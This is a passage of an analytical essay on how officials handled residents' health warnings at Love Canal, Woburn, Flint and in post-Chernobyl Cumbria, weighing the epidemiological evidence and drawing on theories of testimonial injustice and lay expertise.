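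Nick Lyon, the former state health director, had faced nine charges of involuntary manslaughter. He told House (2026), in *Dana Nessel report defends failed Flint water case. Others unready to forgive*, that the report's section about him repeated claims that prosecutors had never properly investigated or substantiated. Snyder's lawyer criticised the team for not screening out documents that might have been confidential between the defendants and their lawyers. The Flint activist Melissa Mays said she had wanted to know why it happened, and Nessel "could offer us none of that".

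## Love Canal and Woburn: residents' own health studies and their disputed evidence

Flint's residents could compare their water with a legal limit. At Love Canal in New York State and Woburn in Massachusetts, residents were counting miscarriages and children with leukaemia. There was no legal limit for these, so residents had to show that the numbers were higher than normal. Both communities organised their own health studies, and scientists still disagree about what those studies proved.

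The sociologist Phil Brown named this kind of work *popular epidemiology*. *Popular epidemiology and toxic waste contamination* (1992), which draws mainly on Woburn, defines it as a process in which lay people gather data and direct the knowledge and resources of experts to understand a disease, treat and prevent it, and remove the contaminants responsible. In Brown's typical sequence, people notice illnesses and pollution separately, then suspect a connection and share what they have noticed. They question officials and form a group. Under pressure, an agency carries out a study, which usually finds no link, so the group recruits its own scientists. Lawsuits and confrontation often follow, and members press the agency to confirm their findings.

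Unlike volunteers who count birds for an ornithologist, residents who do popular epidemiology choose the question themselves and want somebody to act on the answer, so they have a stake in the result. In the interview *The Lifesaving Work of the Man Behind "A Civil Action"*, Discover asked Brown what stops such researchers from skewing their work. He replied that their scientific partners are highly visible as the residents' allies and would ruin their own careers by faking data. That is a fair answer about fraud, but a scientist's visibility doesn't stop honest people from remembering and reporting illness unevenly.

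A warning like those at Love Canal and Woburn contains four claims:

- a contaminant has escaped
- people have breathed, drunk or touched it
- more of them are ill than one would expect
- the contaminant made them ill

Chemists can often determine from a few samples whether there is contamination. Exposure is harder to establish because it usually began years before anyone measured it. An excess of disease can be real even if the contaminant didn't cause it. People who argue about whether a community "was right" often have different claims in mind.

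### Love Canal: the first evacuation

Love Canal was an abandoned trench in Niagara Falls, ten feet deep and covering 16 acres. Between 1942 and 1953, Hooker Chemical filled it with about 21,800 tons of waste containing at least 200 chemicals. The company then sold the site to the city's Board of Education, which built a school there, and houses went up along both sides. Heavy rain in 1976 and 1977 raised the water table, and some of the waste came to the surface, according to the state health department study *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2009).

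Contamination next to the canal was soon beyond dispute. The department tested the basement air of the 99 houses bordering the canal, and 33 clearly contained chlorotoluene, a chemical seldom found in household products. Only four of 256 houses in the streets beyond had even a trace. These figures come from the department's provisional report, *Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes in the Love Canal Area* (Vianna, Polan and colleagues, 1980). The department also found about one and a half times the expected number of miscarriages in the row of houses nearest the canal.

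In August 1978 the state health commissioner, Robert Whalen, declared an emergency, closed the school and recommended that pregnant women and young children leave the two nearest rings of houses. Within a week the governor announced that the state would buy houses there, and it eventually bought 238, according to the *Love Canal StoryMap*. WBFO's *Love Canal and the Niagara Falls housewives who shook the world* (2016) recounts that officials told everyone further out that they were not at risk.

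Lois Gibbs lived two blocks from the dump and had a child at the school. She went door to door asking neighbours about their health, then founded a homeowners' association that came to represent more than 1,000 families. When residents marked illnesses on a map, the cases seemed to cluster. Older residents pointed out that the clusters followed stream beds that had once crossed the canal. Builders had filled in the streams, known locally as *swales*, with rubble and other loose material that water could still flow through. If chemicals were travelling along the swales, a house several streets away could be more contaminated than one much nearer the canal.

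Gibbs told state officials what she was finding in mid-September 1978, and they called it "useless housewife data", according to her testimony six months later (*Testimony Presented to the House Sub-committee on Oversight & Investigations*, Gibbs, 1979). WBFO reports that the phrase referred to the later, full health survey. If Gibbs's dating is right, the officials were dismissing her early work on the stream beds, for which she had consulted old photographs and a soil specialist at the University of Buffalo.

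### Beverly Paigen's survey

The residents took their map to Beverly Paigen, a cancer researcher at an institute within the state health department. Like the officials, she doubted their data and did not use it, but she showed them how to collect better data. Paigen told the same congressional subcommittee in *Health Hazards at Love Canal* (1979) that the residents set aside everything they had gathered and started again with a systematic telephone survey. They asked every household how many people lived there, for how long, and what illnesses they had had. More than 75% of homes took part.

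She listed three weaknesses in the new survey herself. Lay people were reporting diseases to other lay people, both sides had an interest in the outcome, and she had no money to check the answers against medical records. To reduce these problems, she concentrated on illnesses that a doctor would have diagnosed and named. She also compared "wet" homes, those on former streams, ponds and swamps, with dry homes in the same neighbourhood. Exaggeration would cancel out in this comparison if everyone near Love Canal exaggerated to the same degree.

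| Outcome and source | Wet homes | Dry homes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth defects, residents' survey | 24 of 120 (20.0%) | 12 of 176 (6.8%) | 2.9 |
| Birth defects, state's figures | 15 of 120 (12.5%) | 9 of 176 (5.1%) | 2.4 |
| Urinary disease, residents' survey | 22 of 314 (7.0%) | 21 of 826 (2.5%) | 2.8 |

The two rows on birth defects allow a rough check on the residents' reporting. The state, which verified its cases with doctors, counted fewer defects than the survey did. The difference was somewhat larger for the wet homes, as one would expect if families there reported more freely, but the ratio in the state's count was still well above 2. The defects in the survey ranged from minor ones, such as webbed toes or an extra tooth, to serious ones, such as heart and kidney abnormalities.

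Other comparisons were weaker. Among women now living in wet homes, 25% of pregnancies had ended in miscarriage, about three times the 8.5% that Paigen gave for pregnancies before the move to Love Canal. The 8.5% rate is suspiciously low. The state's researchers took 15% as normal in some of their calculations, which would make the increase about 1.7-fold. Some of the increase may also be due to age, since women are older in their later pregnancies and miscarriage becomes more common with age.

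The most famous figure is that 56% of the children born between 1974 and 1978 had birth defects. WBFO applies it to the whole neighbourhood, but in Paigen's testimony it refers to nine of 16 children, all born in wet homes. With so few births, a 95% confidence interval is roughly 33% to 77%. Even 33% would be alarming if the diagnoses were sound, but the figure does not measure the rate in the dry homes, where most people lived.

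Paigen also surveyed 101 of the evacuated families, and 67 reported a major improvement in health. This is poor evidence that chemicals had made them ill, because people who have just left a place they believed was poisoning them may well feel better whatever caused their symptoms. She recommended that the state immediately move the 140 families in wet homes.

### What the state found along the stream beds

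On 25 October 1978 the health department announced that it had no evidence of excess miscarriages between 93rd and 103rd Streets. It had examined the figures street by street, moving away from the canal. This made sense for a danger that faded with distance, but the stream beds ran across the streets, so every street had both wet and dry homes, which diluted any excess along the streams. When Paigen and a toxicologist presented the residents' findings a week later, the department said the information "was not gathered in a scientific fashion".

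The health department changed its position within about three months. In December it accepted that contamination extended beyond the first two rows of houses and that the stream beds might have carried it. In February 1979 it announced that miscarriages were about twice as common in the wet areas as in the dry ones. David Axelrod, the new health commissioner, credited Paigen with the discovery, according to Gibbs. He recommended temporary relocation for pregnant women and children under two in a six-block area.

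The department's study was much better protected against bias than the residents' survey. Vianna and colleagues used door-to-door interviewers who did not know which hypotheses they were testing, and more than 98% of adults took part. Engineers at Cornell University, who also did not know the hypotheses, located the old depressions from aerial photographs. The researchers accepted 25 of the 27 miscarriages reported by women in the wet area, after checking with doctors and hospitals or considering the woman's later medical history. Lay reporting of miscarriages was evidently quite accurate.

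The wet area had 1.9 times as many miscarriages as the dry area's rate would predict. Babies there were 2.2 times as likely to have a low birth weight as babies in upstate New York, with a 95% interval of 1.23 to 3.63. The birth-weight finding is more reliable because the data came from birth certificates rather than from anyone's memory.

However, the state's study was not a fully independent test of the pattern residents had noticed among illnesses in their neighbourhood, because it included many of the same families. A coincidence in those families' histories would have appeared in both studies. The researchers had small numbers to work with and wrote that there was no direct evidence that the canal's chemicals had caused the problems.

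The state's dates also conflict with Paigen's. She reported that most people believed the flow of chemicals had recently worsened, and the nine children with birth defects seemed to support this. In the state's figures, miscarriages in the wet area peaked in the 1960s and had fallen to the level of other areas by 1975. The state counted only three babies with a birth defect or low birth weight among 20 born in the wet area from 1969 to 1978. The two studies had different rules for including births and defects, but the gap is hard to explain by that alone.

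Later excavation suggested that the residents were right about where the contamination was but wrong about how it got there. *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2008) reports that digging up the main swale revealed no sign that chemicals had flowed along its bottom, only scattered, low-level contamination in the fill. Builders had probably used contaminated soil to fill the swale, a possibility that Vianna and colleagues had already raised.

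### The chromosome study and the second evacuation

In January 1980 the EPA had a Houston laboratory, Biogenics, look for damaged chromosomes in the blood of 36 residents from the worst affected area. The laboratory judged that 11 had abnormalities. It reported that residents appeared to be at greater risk of cancer, miscarriage and having children with birth defects, but advised caution because there was no control group.

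The missing controls were a fundamental flaw, because healthy people have some damaged chromosomes and ordinary viral infections can cause more. Nobody could say whether 11 out of 36 was high without samples from similar people elsewhere, examined blind by the same technicians. The EPA released the results in May, to enormous publicity. On 21 May the EPA and New York State announced the temporary relocation of more residents, some 700 families according to Time's *Another look at Love Canal*. Congress authorised money for the relocation that July.

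The governor had already appointed a panel of five doctors on 4 June to review the Love Canal health studies. In October 1980 the panel reported that nobody had demonstrated acute effects such as liver or nerve poisoning, and that chronic effects had been "neither established or ruled out". It called the release of the chromosome study a disservice to the residents, many of whom now believed only the worst news about their health. The panel also noted that a respected geneticist had examined the laboratory's slides and confirmed its observations in all essential details, although this did not make up for the study's lack of controls.

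The panel also criticised officials. In 1978 the state had called the site a "public health time bomb", partly because the law required a finding of "great and imminent peril" before the commissioner could act. The panel thought there should be a way to obtain emergency money without frightening everyone. The EPA had refused to fund chromosome studies when the state asked in 1978, and later commissioned one without consulting the state.

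The doctors criticized Paigen just as harshly. Reason's *Love Canal, Three Decades Later* quotes a five-member scientific panel's verdict that her study was "literally impossible to interpret". Time reported her reply that it was a voluntary, preliminary effort. The verdict seems too severe, because although her survey could not establish a cause, anyone could use it to decide what to investigate next, and the state had already done so.

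### What later studies of Love Canal found

In 1984, a better chromosome study compared a small group of Love Canal residents with people from another neighbourhood in the same county and found no increase in abnormalities. Gensburg and colleagues consider it well designed, but note that even finding an increase would have been little help in predicting whether any individual would become ill.

A 1981 study of cancer in Niagara Falls found that the lung cancer rate in the census tract that included Love Canal was 1.7 times the expected figure for men and twice the expected figure for women. But lung cancer was also elevated in other tracts and in the city as a whole, and the researchers had no information on smoking. The study found no excess of nine other cancers, but it ended in 1977, too early to detect slow-developing cancers.

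A 1984 state study of birth weights looked again at the swales. *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents, Niagara Falls, New York* (Austin and colleagues, 2011) describes it and a 1985 study. Both found more low-weight babies among owners of wet homes than among owners of dry ones, but neither found more at Love Canal as a whole than in an outside comparison group. If the wet homes were really more exposed, the neighbourhood average would hide the effect, and the comparison between wet and dry homes would be more informative. Austin and colleagues doubt that the wet-or-dry distinction measured exposure precisely.

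The state's long-term study followed people it had interviewed between 1978 and 1982. Its main results, compared with New York State outside New York City, were as follows.

| Outcome, to 1996 | Cases | Ratio to expected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All deaths | 725 | 1.04 | 0.96 to 1.12 |
| Deaths from heart attack | not stated here | 1.39 | 1.16 to 1.66 |
| Deaths from injury and poisoning | 62 | 1.41 | 1.08 to 1.81 |
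| All cancers | 304 | 0.95 | 0.83 to 1.05 |
| Bladder cancer | 23 | 1.44 | 0.91 to 2.16 |
| Kidney cancer | 12 | 1.48 | 0.76 to 2.58 |

The heart-attack excess disappeared when the researchers compared former residents with the rest of Niagara County, so it probably reflects something about the region. The excess of deaths from injury and poisoning remained. The results rule out a large overall increase in cancer, but not a moderate increase in bladder or kidney cancer, which other studies have linked to similar chemicals.

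Reason treats the follow-up as vindicating the sceptics. That is fair for total deaths and total cancers, but less so for births. Austin and colleagues found a statistically significant excess of premature births among children born at Love Canal before the evacuations. They also cite blood samples taken at the time, which showed higher levels of two of the canal's chemicals in the people who lived closest to it. This is good evidence that residents were exposed, at least near the dump.

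The follow-up could not really test the residents' theory about the swales. It classified only 125 people as having lived on a swale or a contaminated "hot spot", fewer than half the number Paigen had counted in wet homes. Six of the interviewed adults in this group developed cancer, about as many as the researchers expected, but the result was compatible with anything from less than half the normal risk to more than double. The study also left out cancers diagnosed before 1979 and included only about 60% of the people who had lived in the area in the 1960s. The epidemiologist Richard Clapp adds in *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished* (2009) that former residents were still fairly young in 1996 and that nobody had measured their exposure before 1978.

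### Woburn: a list of sick children and two closed wells

Anne Anderson's young son Jimmy fell ill with leukaemia in Woburn, near Boston, in 1972. She met other local families whose children had the same rare disease, began keeping track of the cases, and suspected the tap water. When she asked state officials to test it, they said they could not do so at one person's request.

The state eventually tested the water for a different reason. In May 1979, after abandoned barrels of industrial waste were discovered near two city wells, known as G and H, the state found solvents in both wells and closed them. The water contained 267 parts per billion of trichloroethylene and 21 of tetrachloroethylene, according to *Modeled exposure to tetrachloroethylene-contaminated drinking water and the occurrence of birth defects*. The federal limit for each, set years later, is 5. Anderson had been right to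 suspect the water, though the tests did not show what had caused her son's illness.

Anderson and her pastor, Bruce Young, then collected more cases and plotted them on a map. The state and the CDC investigated and confirmed an excess. In January 1981 they reported 12 cases of childhood leukaemia in Woburn between 1969 and 1979, when 5.3 would have been expected. The CDC's formula gives a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 3.7 times the expected number. The investigators found nothing that distinguished the sick children's families from others, and nobody knew what had been in the water before 1979. They reached no conclusion about the cause.

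### The Harvard study and its critics

Anderson and Young took their case to Harvard, where the biostatisticians Steven Lagakos and Marvin Zelen agreed to help. The project had little money, so residents carried out a large telephone survey about pregnancies and children's illnesses. The researchers combined the results with a model of the city's pipes, which estimated how much of each household's water had come from wells G and H, and when. This improved on a map of cases because it allowed comparisons between households within Woburn.

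Lagakos, Wessen and Zelen published the study in 1986. Children whose homes had received more water from the two wells were more likely to have leukaemia. The study also linked the water to some birth defects and other childhood illnesses.

Critics objected to using residents as interviewers. Brown replied, according to Discover, that the researchers had trained them to avoid bias and could not have done the work without them. The objection is stronger for minor birth defects and childhood illnesses, which are easier to remember selectively, than for leukaemia, because an interviewer cannot easily persuade a family to report a case that no doctor diagnosed. Critics also questioned how the researchers had grouped different birth defects together.

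The critics seem to have been right about birth defects. A follow-up study again found higher rates of certain defects in Woburn, but its investigators attributed this to more thorough case-finding there than in the comparison population. *Modeled exposure to tetrachloroethylene-contaminated drinking water and the occurrence of birth defects* explains that the defects were also about as frequent after the wells closed as before. If the water had caused them, they should have become rarer.

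State investigations gave the leukaemia finding more support. By 1986 the state had counted 21 cases since 1969, against about 5.5 expected. It then compared 19 of the children with 37 healthy children of similar age, using a new model of the water system to estimate their exposure, and published the results in 2002. The study reported an *odds ratio*, which is the odds of exposure among the sick children divided by the odds among the healthy ones, so a ratio of 1 means no association. For exposure during the mother's pregnancy, the ratio was 8.33, with a 95% interval of 0.73 to 94.67.

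With so few children, the data were compatible with anything from a slight reduction in risk to a ninetyfold increase. Still, the risk rose with the estimated amount of contaminated water the mother had received, and this trend was statistically significant. Exposure between birth and diagnosis was not associated with leukaemia. Childhood leukaemia in Woburn later fell back to normal, and the town went eight consecutive years without a new case. This decline would be expected if the wells had been responsible, but also if a chance cluster had ended.

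A study this small was unlikely to give a clear answer. *Inconclusive by Design* (Lewis, Keating and Russell, 1992), a report for two campaign groups, accuses federal health agencies of choosing such studies so that they could reassure the public. The complaint about small numbers is sound, but it doesn't show that the agencies meant to mislead anyone, since the number of children with leukaemia limited the size of the Woburn study.

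### Which claims held up

| Claim | Love Canal | Woburn |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Proved at the canal; patchy and mostly low-level further out | Proved in wells G and H |
| Exposure | Proved near the canal; uncertain along the swales | Very likely for homes the wells supplied; amounts uncertain |
| Excess disease | Good evidence for some birth outcomes; none for total cancers or deaths | Good evidence for childhood leukaemia; doubtful for birth defects |
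| Cause | Unproved | Unproved, but plausible for leukaemia |

The residents were most reliable about where to look. Gibbs's neighbours knew where the streams had been, and Anderson knew which families had a sick child. Neither fact was in an official file. The residents were less reliable about mechanisms and the size of the danger, but the professionals could not settle those questions either.

Officials had good reasons to question self-reported illness, small numbers and the lack of control groups, but those objections applied mainly to how much disease there was and what caused it. They were no reason for Love Canal officials to ignore a map of old streams, which anyone could check against aerial photographs. The department's own announcement that the miscarriage rate was normal also had a weakness, because its street-by-street analysis was poorly suited to finding the pattern the residents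 had described.

Following up a warning can also hurt residents. The panel described more than two years of intense fear at Love Canal and homes that had lost nearly all their value, and the chromosome study increased the fear without showing whether anyone was ill. Investigators never confirm a cause for most reported disease clusters, so an agency that evacuated a neighbourhood after every report would do a great deal of harm.

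But Anderson wanted a water test, not an evacuation, and a test is cheap and frightens few people. It would have been worth doing even if the leukaemia cases were a coincidence, because a city should not supply anybody with water containing that much solvent. The state closed the wells in 1979 without knowing what had made Jimmy Anderson ill, and nobody has established the cause since.

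## Why experts and agencies dismissed residents

When Anne Anderson asked Massachusetts officials to test Woburn's water, they said they could not do so at one person's request. They may have been following a rule, or they may have thought a worried mother was an unreliable witness, considered one family's illness too little evidence, or wanted to avoid finding an expensive problem. More than one of these explanations could be true, but they would need different remedies. A course on prejudice would not change a rule against testing for individuals, and abolishing the rule would not help if officials were afraid of the result.

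### Prejudice about the speaker

The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term *testimonial injustice* for cases in which prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker too little credibility. *Testimonial Injustice* (Fricker, 2007) begins with a scene from the film *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Ripley has murdered her fiancé. The fiancé's father tells her that "there's female intuition, and then there are facts". He means well, but his prejudice makes him miss the truth and wrongs Marge as a person capable of knowing things. Fricker accepts that people have to rely on stereotypes when they judge strangers, and that some stereotypes are accurate enough. She argues that the hearer's duty is to match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth.

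Officials at Love Canal called Lois Gibbs's findings "useless housewife data", which was close to the father's line. This is the clearest sign of prejudice in the four cases, because being a housewife has no bearing on whether a stream once crossed a street. Beverly Paigen also doubted the residents' first map, but she objected to how they had collected the data.

Under Fricker's definition, a hearer who misjudges someone's expertise through an honest mistake or mere carelessness commits no testimonial injustice. Fricker (2017) explains in *Evolving Concepts of Epistemic Injustice* that deliberate discrediting is also a separate wrong. In Fricker's example from *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, Ripley knows that Marge is right and plays on the father's prejudice to stop him believing her. Chisso behaved more like Ripley than like the father when it disputed the mercury theory in public while hiding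 the result of its own cat experiment.

Prejudice against ordinary residents does not fully explain the dismissals, because people of higher rank with the same message often fared no better. Miguel Del Toral managed drinking-water regulations at the EPA, yet a state spokesman called him a rogue employee. Hajime Hosokawa ran Chisso's hospital, yet the company stopped his experiments. Some of the prejudice against residents may have extended to experts who took their side, but this is hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement in the records.

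A whole city can also lose credibility without any official being prejudiced. Michigan's emergency manager law let an appointee overrule Flint's elected council, including its vote to stop using the river. *Epistemic injustice and epistemic redlining* (2017) describes such laws as discounting the credibility of entire groups, which is hard to explain with theories that look for a prejudiced culprit. Fricker now also accepts a structural form of testimonial injustice. In an example she borrows from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, a court keeps calling the same white men as expert witnesses because nobody has updated its list. People missing from the list are never asked to testify, even though nobody has disbelieved them.

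Fricker's own remedy, as 1000-Word Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* (2020) summarises it, is for hearers to make a habit of noticing when prejudice has lowered their opinion of a speaker and working to correct that. This might have helped Gibbs, but it would not have restored the voting power of Flint's council.

### Harms without a name

Fricker's other concept, *hermeneutical injustice*, occurs when people cannot make sense of an experience, or cannot get others to understand it, because their group has had too little part in shaping the ideas that everyone uses. The standard example is a woman whose boss molested her before the phrase "sexual harassment" existed. She could describe each incident, but her employer had no category of complaint for them. Even a sympathetic listener may fail to understand such an experience.

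Love Canal is a better example of this than Modō. The state found the excess of miscarriages beyond the houses nearest the canal only after it adopted the residents' distinction between wet and dry homes. The villagers of Modō reported a plague of mice when their cats were dying of mercury poisoning. They had no name for the disease, but in 1954 nobody else did either, so their ignorance was not obviously an injustice.

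### Standards of proof

Scientists have good reason to accept new claims slowly, since other people will build on them. A health agency that borrows their standards can dismiss a correct warning even while treating everyone politely and following every procedure. *Popular epidemiology and toxic waste contamination* found that residents and professionals disagreed about what counts as good data, the customary threshold for statistical significance, and how scientific method should relate to public policy.

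Even a careful study can miss a real risk when few people are exposed. In *Emerging Communication Responsibilities of Epidemiologists* (Sandman, 1991), the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman describes a factory accused of exposing a few hundred people to a one-in-a-thousand risk of cancer. Among 500 people, the exposure would cause half a case on average, while about 200 would develop cancer during their lives anyway, at typical American rates. No study of those people could detect the difference. Sandman thinks telling them there is "no proof" of a risk would be accurate but irresponsible, especially since reducing the exposure sometimes costs less than the study. The chemical company DuPont paid for this work, though the advice does not obviously serve its interests.

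This explanation fits Minamata well. The Ministry of Health would not ban the sale of fish without clear evidence that all the fish in the bay were toxic, and Chisso wanted the poison identified before anyone suspected its wastewater. It also fits the early response at Woburn, where the state was reluctant to act on one family's suspicion.

Scientific caution cannot explain why officials in Flint demanded strong evidence of harm while accepting weak evidence of safety. An official with consistently high standards would have refused to call the water either dangerous or safe. Michigan's spokesman told residents they could relax, based on preliminary results from a test that Del Toral had already criticised in detail.

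### Self-interest

Self-interest can explain why experts and agencies dismissed residents. In all four places, at least one of the bodies that answered residents stood to pay for the problem or take the blame. Even an honest official can settle each doubtful point in the way that causes less trouble, and may sincerely believe the result.

If institutions dismissed residents to protect themselves, their errors should mostly favour the institution. In Flint they did, since the state used its sampling rules to exclude two high readings but did not enforce them against low ones. At Minamata, Chisso's cat experiment is direct evidence that the company protected itself. The trade minister who said it was too early to blame the plant was responsible for promoting industry.

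Love Canal is a partial counterexample to the idea that agencies dismissed residents to protect their own interests. New York's health department knew that moving families would cost the state money, yet it soon confirmed that miscarriages were unusually common in the wet areas. At Woburn, the contaminated wells belonged to the city, so the state officials who turned Anderson down had less to lose than the city did.

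Residents have interests too, such as the value of their homes or a lawsuit. Sandman says epidemiologists at chemical companies and at environmental groups both have a motive to shade their public statements in their own side's direction, and he has no idea which group's statements are more accurate. He recommends arrangements that do not depend on anyone's honesty. Before a study starts, a company could publish an agreement that lets the outside researcher report the results directly to the community. Independent reviewers could approve the methods in advance and check the findings, and at least one reviewer should be inclined to take such risks seriously. Sandman notes that the public readily believes a company's study when it finds harm, so these precautions matter most when the result is reassuring.

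### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

A fifth case, from the north of England, shows how experts can fail when they know their subject but not the place where they are applying it. In May 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on the fells, the high open hills of Cumbria. British scientists and politicians said the effects would be negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas. Scientists expected the ban to last about three weeks, but it became indefinite. In Cumbria it first covered about 500 farms, and about 150 were still restricted when the sociologist Brian Wynne published his study of the affair six years later.

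Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* traces the failed prediction to the soil. The scientists had based their model on observations of alkaline clay, which binds caesium chemically so that plants cannot take it up. On clay, lambs would eat the contaminated grass once, and the grass that grew afterwards would be fairly clean. But the fells have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile. Roots drew it back into the grass, and the lambs ate it again. Researchers had studied how caesium sank through peat and how erosion moved it, but not whether it remained chemically available to plants. The mistake took about two more years to become clear.

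In Wynne's account, the official advice was most obviously wrong about sheep and grazing, which the farmers knew well, though nothing in it suggests that they foresaw the chemistry. Scientists told them to keep lambs on the cleaner valley grass for longer. The valleys have very little grass, and one farmer said it would be "reduced to a desert in days", which would also harm the next year's lambs. Another farmer recalled an official who expected sheep to eat straw. Farmers who took the advice to wait before selling found that the contamination had not fallen and that they had missed the deadline for compensation.

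The scientists also tested whether bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, would reduce contamination. They spread different amounts on fenced plots and compared the sheep in each. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open fell would become less healthy in fenced plots, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given.

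Many farmers suspected that some of the caesium came from Sellafield, a nuclear complex close to the worst-affected area, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Scientists replied that they could tell the sources apart by the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134. Caesium-134 decays much faster, so the ratio is higher in older material. It was about two to one in fallout from Chernobyl and ten to one in material from Sellafield. The scientists said at public meetings that the ratio ruled out Sellafield as the source. They later admitted that only about half of the caesium was from Chernobyl, and that the rest came from other sources, including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire. Farmers who blamed Sellafield for all of the caesium were wrong, but the one who told Wynne "I still think it was here before" was right that some of it predated Chernobyl.

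Wynne argues that the farmers distrusted the scientists because the official response threatened their identity as specialists in hill farming. Their knowledge was unwritten and passed from one generation to the next, so the scientists did not recognise it as knowledge. Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field* questions whether social identity adds much to the explanation. A simpler account explains much of the distrust, since the same experts had already been wrong about the size and duration of the problem and had not admitted either mistake. Wynne's interpretation is more useful for explaining why the scientists ignored advice about the fences that they could easily have followed.

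The government ignored some scientists as well as the farmers. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known the contamination would last and had said so at the time, but that people who thought like physicists dominated the official advisory system. Like Del Toral in Flint, these ecologists had the scientific credentials that the farmers lacked.

### Measurements that could not detect the problem

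Farmers in Cumbria also watched officials measure radioactivity by holding a counter against each sheep's rear while the animal jumped about. One farmer told Wynne that 13 or 14 of his sheep failed, and that the inspector retested those and got the number down to three. It is sensible to repeat doubtful readings, but retesting only the failures can lower the count and never raise it, because it misses contaminated sheep that passed by mistake.

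Honest and competent officials can give wrong answers when they rely on a measurement designed for another purpose. Flint's lead tests were designed to check whether the city complied with a federal rule, so they could not show whether a particular family's water was safe. Flushing the taps before sampling made the results even less informative. Minamata's 1977 criteria for certifying patients were similarly limited because they suited severe poisoning better than mild cases.

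Collecting more of the same data does not solve this problem. If Flint had taken a thousand samples from flushed taps, the result would have been more precise but still misleading. A test is evidence against a complaint only if its result would have been different had the complaint been true, so officials need to check this before they cite the test.

### Research that nobody did

Sociologists of science use the term *undone science* for research that a community would find useful but that nobody has funded or carried out. Because of such gaps in research, "no evidence of harm" can mean either that researchers looked carefully and found nothing or that nobody looked.

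Cumbrian farmers asked the agriculture ministry for measurements of caesium on the high fells from before Chernobyl, so they could check its assurance that there had been no significant contamination. According to Wynne, the ministry first referred them to a document that contained only data from after the accident, then to earlier measurements from the lowland coast. Scientists had done little or no monitoring on the fells, although the 1957 Windscale fire had given them a good reason to. One farmer believed that officials avoided measuring so that they could ask anyone who complained, "what evidence have you?" The missing data do not prove this, because the same gap would exist if the agency had never thought of testing the fells.

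The other cases had similar gaps. Michigan's health department, for example, held blood tests that it did not analyse promptly. *Organizing Under Austerity*, a study of how Flint's residents got the water changed, found that complaints alone did not convince officials. The complaints led to partnerships with researchers, whose evidence supported the residents, and a local foundation then contributed a large sum towards the switch to clean water. A community that cannot interest a researcher such as Marc Edwards may have an equally good case but never be able to prove it.

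Sandman finds it especially galling when experts call residents' stories unreliable and then decline to collect better evidence. But he thinks some studies should not be done, because the population is so small that no result would change anyone's mind. He suggests that researchers and residents fill in tables of imaginary results beforehand and try to agree on which would be alarming and which reassuring. If they can agree, the study is probably worth doing. If no result would settle anything, the money would be better spent on reducing the exposure or on medical advice.

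### The case for filtering

In all these cases, the people who raised the alarm were at least partly right. But most reported disease clusters never lead to a confirmed cause, and officials who investigated every report equally thoroughly would have little time left for the serious ones.

Experimental evidence also suggests that lay people overinterpret what they hear about cancer clusters. In *Lay and expert interpretations of cancer cluster evidence*, Levy, Weinstein and colleagues (2008) gave 551 lay volunteers and 105 epidemiologists a hypothetical story about several cases of cancer on one block. Participants rated 23 facts on a seven-point scale, based on whether each made it more or less likely that something in the town was causing the disease. By epidemiological principles, some facts should have raised the probability, some lowered it and some made no difference.

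On average, the lay volunteers found every neutral fact alarming, as well as more than half of the reassuring ones. The epidemiologists found none of the neutral or reassuring facts alarming. Levy and colleagues suggest that this difference may help explain why officials and communities conflict. An official may list several facts that greatly reduce the chance of an environmental cause, and residents may come away more worried.

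The experiment somewhat favours the experts, because epidemiology supplied the correct answers. It also tested only how people interpret facts they are given, whereas Gibbs's neighbours supplied facts themselves when they remembered where the streams had been. The results are a good reason not to treat a reporter's confidence about the cause as evidence. But a resident who is wrong about how the water affected her can still be right that it turned brown, so the results are no reason to ignore what a reporter saw.

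In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans offer a way to decide whose knowledge should count. They accept that people without qualifications may know things that scientists do not, but they reject the phrase "lay expertise". In their view, the Cumbrian farmers were experts without certificates. The farmers had *contributory expertise*, meaning they knew enough to contribute to a field. To distinguish this from having a stake in the outcome, Collins and Evans imagine London financiers buying the farms and keeping the farmers on as managers. The financiers would gain an owner's right to be consulted, but not the farmers' knowledge of sheep.

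According to Collins and Evans, the farmers lacked *interactional expertise*, the ability to discuss a subject with its specialists in their own terms. AIDS activists in San Francisco gained influence over medical trials only after they learned the language of the science. But only one side needs this ability, so the scientists could have learned enough about hill farming to understand the farmers. If neither side has it, a third person could translate, much as Paigen did at Love Canal.

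Collins and Evans's approach sometimes calls for less public involvement. In 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a train into a nuclear fuel flask in front of spectators and television cameras. The flask survived, and the board's chairman presented this as convincing proof of safety. Other experts pointed out that the organisers had removed the wheels of the flask's wagon and the rails beyond the point of impact, and that leaving either in place might have made the crash more damaging. Few viewers could have known that these details mattered. Collins and Evans also give scientists who speak outside their specialism no more technical authority than any other citizen.

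Expertise seems a good criterion for choosing who helps design a study, but too strict for deciding which reports deserve attention. Anderson was not an expert on leukaemia or water, but her request for a test was reasonable. Collins and Evans themselves accept a wider group of contributors for widely used products, such as cars and personal computers, because using these products gives people relevant experience.

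Wynne thinks Collins and Evans are answering the wrong question, as he argued in his first reply to them, *Seasick on the Third Wave?* (2003), and again in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?* (2008). He says that people know more than experts think, and know some relevant things better than experts do, but he denies ever having claimed that the public knows better than scientists. He thinks the main dispute is over who decides what the issue is. If officials define a controversy about nuclear power as a question of safety alone, they have already excluded people who worry about who controls the technology and whether its operators can be trusted. Wynne thinks every citizen is entitled to a say in what the questions should be, though not in settling the technical answers.

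The Flint case supports Wynne's argument on this point, because state engineers could have been right about what the federal rule permitted and still not have told residents whether the water was safe. But his argument is less useful to an official who understands the question and has to decide whether a particular report is true. That official still needs something like the distinctions Collins and Evans draw.

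### Matching remedies to causes

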